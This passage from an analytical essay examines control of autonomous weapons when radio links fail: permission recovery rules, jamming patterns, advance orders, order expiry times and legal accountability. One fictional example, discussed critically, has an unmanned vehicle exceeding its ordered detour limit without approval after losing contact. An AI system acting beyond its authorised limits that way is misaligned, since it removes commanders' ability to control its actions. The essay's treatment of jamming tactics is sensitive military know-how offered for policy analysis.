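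### Have weapons already chosen their own targets?

An attack can probably continue after the link is lost, but there is little evidence about attacks on people and vehicles. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Ukraine is well placed to observe Russian drones but also has an interest in making them sound alarming. The account describes what the V2U can do but doesn't establish how often it has chosen a target by itself in combat.

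A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The munitions attacked without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, rejects this and states that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. The missing connection doesn't settle whether the drones chose their own targets, because an operator might have selected each target before the drone lost contact or might never have selected one.

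Continuing an attack without a link is easier to justify in defence against drones. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That's convincing as long as the target is a drone, since nobody is on board, but Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft by mistake in 2003. In airspace that commanders have closed to crewed aircraft, an interceptor with a minute of flight left could reasonably finish its attack after losing its link.

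### How does a weapon get its permission back?

Lost radio links often come back, sometimes only for a moment. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli imagines a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite position and correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns briefly. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition regains full permission at once, after a single good reading.

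Oktenli calls the result "permission flapping", in which a weapon switches repeatedly between being allowed to attack and not. An enemy could cause it deliberately with short bursts of jamming, which are cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. The standard engineering remedy is hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, can turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20. Oktenli wants the equivalent for weapons, with permissions that shrink immediately when the evidence behind them fails and return only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these.

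On the patrol, missiles on the rail disarm two seconds after the last valid message. Suppose the software restored permission to fire as soon as the link returned, and a jammer left the link working for only two seconds in every five. Permission would last through those two seconds and the next two, so the aircraft would have permission to fire 80 percent of the time even though the link worked only 40 percent of the time.

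Requiring ten unbroken seconds of contact prevents this, because the link never holds for more than two seconds at a time. But a jammer who has worked out the rule could satisfy it by letting the link through for 12 seconds in every 15.

| When permission returns | Link works 2 seconds in 5 | Link works 12 seconds in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first valid message | 24 switches a minute; permission 80% of the time | 8 switches a minute; permission 93% of the time |
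| After 10 unbroken seconds | Permission ends once and doesn't return | 8 switches a minute; permission 27% of the time |
| When a person renews it, after 10 unbroken seconds | Permission ends once and doesn't return | No permission unless a person acts in time |

A waiting time alone therefore can't prevent an enemy from influencing when a weapon may fire. Requiring new input from the pilot is a better safeguard, because an enemy who can jam the link still can't easily forge the pilot's approval, provided commands are properly authenticated.

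Waiting also has a cost when nobody is jamming. If the control station sends one message a second and each arrives with probability p, the average wait for n in a row is

(p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p) seconds.

Receiving ten messages in a row takes an average of 19 seconds if one message in ten is lost at random, and nearly two minutes if three in ten are. Oktenli gives no number of seconds, and thinks a defensive weapon facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest choice to whoever writes the requirement.

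His other suggestion is to restore a permission only if the evidence that justified it still holds, since the link's return shows only that communication works again. The crew has to identify the truck again if they lost sight of it in the meantime, if the software has changed, or if the aircraft has revised its estimate of its own position.

Oktenli also wants testers to try to defeat the recovery rule. The Pentagon already requires tests of AI-enabled weapons under electronic attack, but he says it doesn't explicitly treat permission over time as something to measure. Testers could pulse a jammer during a trial, plot what the weapon was allowed to do at each second, and check whether permission ever returned too early. The idea seems useful and inexpensive, but it is only a proposal so far, and he reports no trials of it.

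### Does caution give the enemy a safe place?

Oktenli argues that a weapon that loses its link should lose only those permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still navigate, watch, keep track of a target, relay data or return. He raises the objection that if weapons stop attacking when the link fails, an enemy can protect anything by jamming the area around it. He replies that leaving full permissions in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission" when the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications.

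This reply works fairly well for the patrol. The aircraft can keep its camera on the truck during the outage and record where it goes. When the link returns, the crew may still be able to attack, or at least learn where the weapons went. A jammer that transmits continuously also gives away its position.

A rule that lets the attack continue can also help the enemy. Suppose the aircraft fires at the last selected truck whenever the link fails. An enemy who knows this can trigger the strike by jamming the link, and could wait to do so until the truck is beside a crowded market.

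Oktenli's rule prevents an enemy from switching the weapon on, but makes it easier to keep the weapon off by jamming. A jammer needs to block only one message in every ten to stop the aircraft from ever reaching ten unbroken seconds, so it can be silent 90 percent of the time. An armed force that adopts the rule should expect this and have another way to reach important targets, such as a crewed aircraft or a drone on a cable.

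The lost opportunities matter less when the weapon is cheap. Attack drones in Ukraine can cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and the government set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. If jamming defeated four out of five drones, a hit would take five drones on average, or about $2,000 at that price. The extra attempts would also take pilots' time and expose them to danger, but this is still a modest burden for keeping the choice of target with a person.

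The objection is much stronger when a machine is holding ground. In late 2025, Ukraine's armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days, controlled by soldiers in safe locations. If such a robot stops firing when it loses its link, attackers can jam it and walk past. Letting it keep watching does little to protect the troops behind it. Yet a robot that fired at anyone who approached might shoot surrendering soldiers or its own side. A robot that seldom moves is well suited to control by cable, perhaps with a second cable along a different route. Where that's impossible, commanders need other troops or weapons that can cover the position.

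Some targets may justify an exception. Oktenli would allow attacks on certain classes of target without a link if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would require fresh confirmation from outside for others. An enemy warship far from civilian shipping might qualify for attack on sensor agreement alone, but a truck on a village road would clearly need outside confirmation.

### The patrol's entry for a lost link

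This entry covers only the attack, since flying the aircraft home follows the recovery entry. After a short gap in contact, such as three seconds, the crew can check the onboard video to see whether the target is still the same truck. After a long gap, such as three minutes, too much may have changed, and the commander has to decide again.

The entry also uses the troops' relay radio, which may still work when the satellite link doesn't. The troops can tell the aircraft to abort but can't tell it to fire, because a needless stop does far less harm than a needless attack.

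| Field | Entry for an attack when the link drops |
|---|---|
| Task | Deal with any attack under way, from the last valid message until the crew has regained control and checked the weapons |
| Person who decides | Before release, the commander on what a missile in flight should do; after a gap, the pilot on re-arming if it lasted less than ten seconds, otherwise the commander on a new authorisation |
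| Information needed | Before release, how steady the link has been and whether the diversion point is empty; after a gap, its length, the weapon status, and video of the truck and its surroundings |
| Time available | Two seconds before missiles on the rail disarm; five before a missile in flight diverts; ten unbroken seconds of contact before anyone may re-arm |
| What the machine may do alone | Disarm; track the truck and record; move the laser to the diversion point; never select a target, arm a missile or release one |
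| How to intervene | Restore the link; the troops can send an abort command over the relay radio |
| Default behaviour | No new attack; a missile in flight diverts if the link dropped in its first 20 seconds and otherwise continues to the truck, unless the commander ordered something else before release |
| Record kept | Times of the last and first valid messages, every change of permission, laser position, onboard video, and who approved re-arming |

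The pilot can avoid the worst case by not firing over an unreliable link. If the link has been dropping at random about twice every ten minutes, the chance that it will drop during a 30-second flight is 1 − e^(−0.1), or nearly 10 percent. The chance is far higher if an enemy sees the launch and switches on a jammer.

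## Can orders given in advance count as control?

If the link drops while one of the patrol's missiles is in flight, the software moves the laser to an empty field because the commander chose that field before launch. Nobody is in contact with the aircraft, but it is carrying out a human decision. Some authors think armed forces could run much longer missions this way. Set out in steps, their argument is:

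1. Commanders already control distant soldiers through orders.
2. An order can fix the aims of a mission and its limits.
3. Engineers can build a machine that keeps within those limits.
4. Control therefore doesn't require live contact.

### Commanding soldiers out of sight

Most Western armies would accept the first premise. They say they practise mission command, in which the commander sets the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest. The idea goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues in Australia. The law doesn't expect commanders to watch every shot either. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), argues that their legal duties follow from control over the whole operation, not over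 each pull of the trigger. (Miller is a US Army lawyer but was writing in a personal capacity.)

However, the soldiers also exercise some of the control. A platoon without a radio may find that the enemy has left a house and a family has moved in, and it will hold fire even if its orders never mentioned families. The absent commander still has authority over the platoon and responsibility for it, but the soldiers made the judgment that saved the family. An order to a machine has to replace that judgment or limit the mission so tightly that no such judgment is needed.

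### Directives modelled on medicine

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed a way to write advance orders in a 2023 chapter called *Meaningful Human Command*. The proposal adapts the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would govern a machine during a stated period when nobody can intervene.

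The commander would prepare the advance orders with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events that are too fast to follow and speeding up those so slow that attention drifts. Commanding officers would sign the orders before the operation.

Devitt suggests nine entries for a directive: the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the lines of responsibility, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records for later review. The manufacturer would be responsible for the autonomous functions it designed, and the commander for the behaviour he or she authorised. Soldiers near the machine might have a duty to watch it and step in. Senior commanders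 would have to understand the directives under their command and accept ultimate responsibility.

Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent. A commander who was shown only part of the evidence can't be morally responsible for the outcome, so whoever withheld the rest is presumably to blame instead.

Dividing responsibility between manufacturer and commander could still leave some errors that neither accepts. If the machine mistakes a tractor for a tank, the manufacturer may say that nobody tested it on farmland, and the commander may say that recognising tanks was the manufacturer's job. A directive would have to state the conditions in which the manufacturer vouches for the machine, and who is responsible for it outside those conditions.

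Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence shows that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illnesses and treatments. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it can't reconsider the agreement. Restricting the machine does help, but if it can't depart from its orders, it will carry them out even when they no longer make sense, whereas a doctor can notice that a directive no longer fits the patient. Civilians near a target also haven't agreed to the risks, as patients have.

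The chapter argues only that if an autonomous weapon is justified at all, somebody should write down why and within what limits. It doesn't recommend any particular weapon. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defences.

The second premise holds up best for narrow tasks like these. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, lists much the same limits on targets, time and place as the Red Cross proposes. It also says that a weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. But planners can't foresee everything that happens within those limits. Devitt notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British troops at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

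### A vehicle that exceeded its limit

Hepworth and colleagues want to give machines more freedom than Devitt does. The commander would state an intent instead of listing permitted actions, and the machine would work out how to achieve it, perhaps delegating parts of the task to other machines. They call this meaningful human command and want it to replace meaningful human control. In their view, control requires constant oversight, which slows machines down and gives an enemy a link to jam. However, Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control does not require constant oversight.

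In their main example, which is fictional, an unmanned ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to hospital through a battle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

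Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose of saving a life while staying hidden. That seems right for an ambulance. But the third premise is that the machine keeps within its limits, and this vehicle relaxes them when it loses contact. If it were carrying a missile and the limit were the edge of a village, the same reasoning could let it attack inside the village because destroying the truck was the mission's purpose, and the commander could approve the attack only after it had happened.

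The third premise is strongest for limits that a machine can check with a clock and a map. It is easy to build a weapon that stays inside a square until 14:10, at least if nobody feeds it false positions. "Attack only military trucks" is harder, since software can report a truck with 95 percent confidence when, in Devitt's example, the objects are cardboard cut-outs. A machine can't check "avoid excessive harm" by measurement. An armed force could therefore let a weapon do less than its orders allow, such as by holding fire or turning back early, but never let it extend its own area, time or list of targets.

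### Miller's minimum

Miller starts from the limits that are easiest to enforce. On this account, meaningful human control is whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly, and a weapon's design must let commanders do three things:

- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain it to their forces;
- limit at least the time and place in which it operates;
- find out afterwards why it did something unexpected.

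Miller imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, use it when there is little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopter crews, who are better at telling tanks from civilian vehicles, could cover the towns. If the weapon has to work closer to people, the commander might add no-fire areas around hospitals and religious buildings, or require a human supervisor.

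Jamming could cut that supervisor off, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the weapon should do if that happens. Miller would let it continue only if the attack would have been lawful without supervision. If the weapon can't follow such an instruction, the commander should plan as though nobody were supervising it. This is a good rule, because otherwise an armed force could justify a risky attack by promising supervision that the enemy can remove.

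### Could a machine refuse?

Soldiers can understand an order and refuse it. If they are told to attack a building and find people surrendering there, the law requires them not to shoot. A machine would hold its fire only if somebody had thought of the surrender in advance.

One reply is that planners can write reasons to stop into the order, and software won't ignore them out of fear or a wish for revenge. This works only for situations that the planners foresaw and the sensors can recognise. A bedsheet hung from a window as a white flag, for example, may look like laundry. Another reply is that a homing missile can't refuse an order either, yet few people think that launching one is always wrong. This comparison holds because most missiles fly for seconds or minutes, which leaves little time for a reason to refuse to arise.

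Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a well-tested vehicle, but the vehicle has no opinion of the commander. It won't suspect that an order is based on a mistake, as an experienced sergeant might.

### How quickly does an order go out of date?

Suppose the patrol's commander wants to destroy an isolated ammunition bunker even if the link fails. The commander has selected the target, so the attack is still semi-autonomous in American terms. The crew looks at the bunker and sees nobody. However, herders pass that way at random, on average one group every two hours. The chance that no group has arrived *t* hours later is

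e^(−t/2),

which is about 92 percent after 10 minutes, 61 percent after an hour and 37 percent after two hours. The order hasn't changed in that time, but the fact that made it acceptable has probably stopped being true.

The commander can turn this into an expiry time. If groups arrive every *m* minutes on average and the commander will accept a chance *r* that one has arrived unseen, the order should last no longer than

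T = −m ln(1 − r).

| Average time between groups | Longest life of the order if r is 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| 2 days | 2½ hours |

The 5 percent is only an illustration. The law sets no such figure, and a commander could accept a greater risk for a more important target. Elapsed time has to be counted from when somebody last saw the area clearly, not from when the commander signed the order, and it has to include the missile's flight.

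Herders also leave, so if each group stays for half an hour on average, the chance that somebody is there levels off at about 22 percent, and is almost there within two hours. By then the commander knows little more than if the crew had never checked.

Software on the aircraft can keep the order valid for longer by watching for people and holding fire if it sees any. If it detects four groups out of five, regardless of conditions, the order stays valid for about half an hour instead of six minutes. These figures are best treated as upper limits, because people don't arrive at random. They come on market days or flee fighting elsewhere, possibly all at once. The order can also become invalid while the area is still empty, since a ceasefire may begin while the aircraft is out of contact.

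Limits of place matter just as much, because the expiry time depends on where the weapon is. Six minutes may be reasonable at the bunker, but on a village road where somebody passes every five minutes, the same order would have lasted 15 seconds. An order without a boundary can't have a sensible expiry time. Roadblocks help with both limits by reducing how many people can arrive.

The patrol's lost-link rules forbid any release without contact and disarm the missiles after two seconds. An attack on the bunker would need a written exception:

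| Field | Entry for an attack on advance orders |
|---|---|
| Task | Destroy one bunker that the commander selected while the link was working |
| Person who decides | The commander, by name, after legal advice; a new commander has to renew the order |
| Information needed | A clear, wide view of the surroundings; how often people pass; how reliably the software detects them |
| Time available | Six minutes from the crew's last clear view to impact |
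| What the machine may do alone | Release one missile, which the pilot has already armed, at the bunker's fixed position; hold fire; never change the target, area or expiry time |
| How to intervene | Restore the link; the troops can send an abort command over the relay radio |
| Default behaviour | If anyone appears or the order expires, disarm and follow the lost-link plan |
| Record kept | The signed order, the test results behind it, onboard video, and why the software fired or held fire |

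### A sound order and a failed machine

If an aircraft kills somebody while it is out of contact, nobody can punish it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised this problem of an accountability gap in 2007, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that people still exercise control by starting the machine. Anyone who presses the button knows that the machine will act alone and may make mistakes, so those mistakes are foreseeable and the person can be to blame for them.

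This is a fairly persuasive account of moral blame, but it may not be enough for a court. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) discuss the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. Appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" to convict a commander for subordinates' crimes. The commander needed information that pointed to actual offences. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader and covers military commanders who "should have known", but even then a commander may get no warning before a fast machine does harm.

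Suppose the order for the bunker was careful, the tests were good, and the missile still hit a herders' camp because of an unknown fault. Miller compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray. The commander reasonably relied on a tested weapon, so the first accident is probably not a crime. But the commander has to report it, and the armed force has to find the cause and prevent it from happening again. A commander who keeps using the weapon in the same way without an investigation could be criminally liable.

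Complex software can fail in a new way each time, and a unit may never hear about another unit's accident, so Miller's claim that a failure can be truly unforeseeable only once is too simple. Investigators also need to work out why the software acted as it did. If they can't, Miller thinks commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the UN experts had deleted a requirement for effects to be "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible, which such an investigation would need.

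A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not anyone goes to prison. Malik and colleagues, who write mainly about cyber weapons, point out that under the rules of state responsibility it doesn't matter who or what carried out the act. A government therefore can't disown the strike by blaming the software. But it owes reparations only if it broke a rule, and a genuine accident may not break any. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons. Without something similar, the herders' families may depend on voluntary payments.

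### A careless order

If the machine executed the order exactly as written, an investigation should examine the people who prepared it. A commander who let the bunker order run for two hours despite knowing about the herders failed to take an obvious precaution. So did one who never asked how often people passed, because commanders have a duty to seek reasonably available information.

Others may share the blame. Miller would hold a senior commander accountable for poor training on the weapon's limits. If headquarters overstated the weapon's reliability, the commander who used it isn't automatically excused, since he or she may have had good reason to doubt the figures. An engineer who hid a bad test result would also be responsible, at least on Devitt's account of informed consent.

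It is harder to prove that a commander was careless when hours separate the order from the attack, because the commander can claim not to have known what the machine would do. Malik and colleagues call this problem "temporal displacement". A signed order with an expiry time makes that excuse less convincing, because it records what the commander knew, when somebody last checked the area, and how long the commander thought that check would stay valid.
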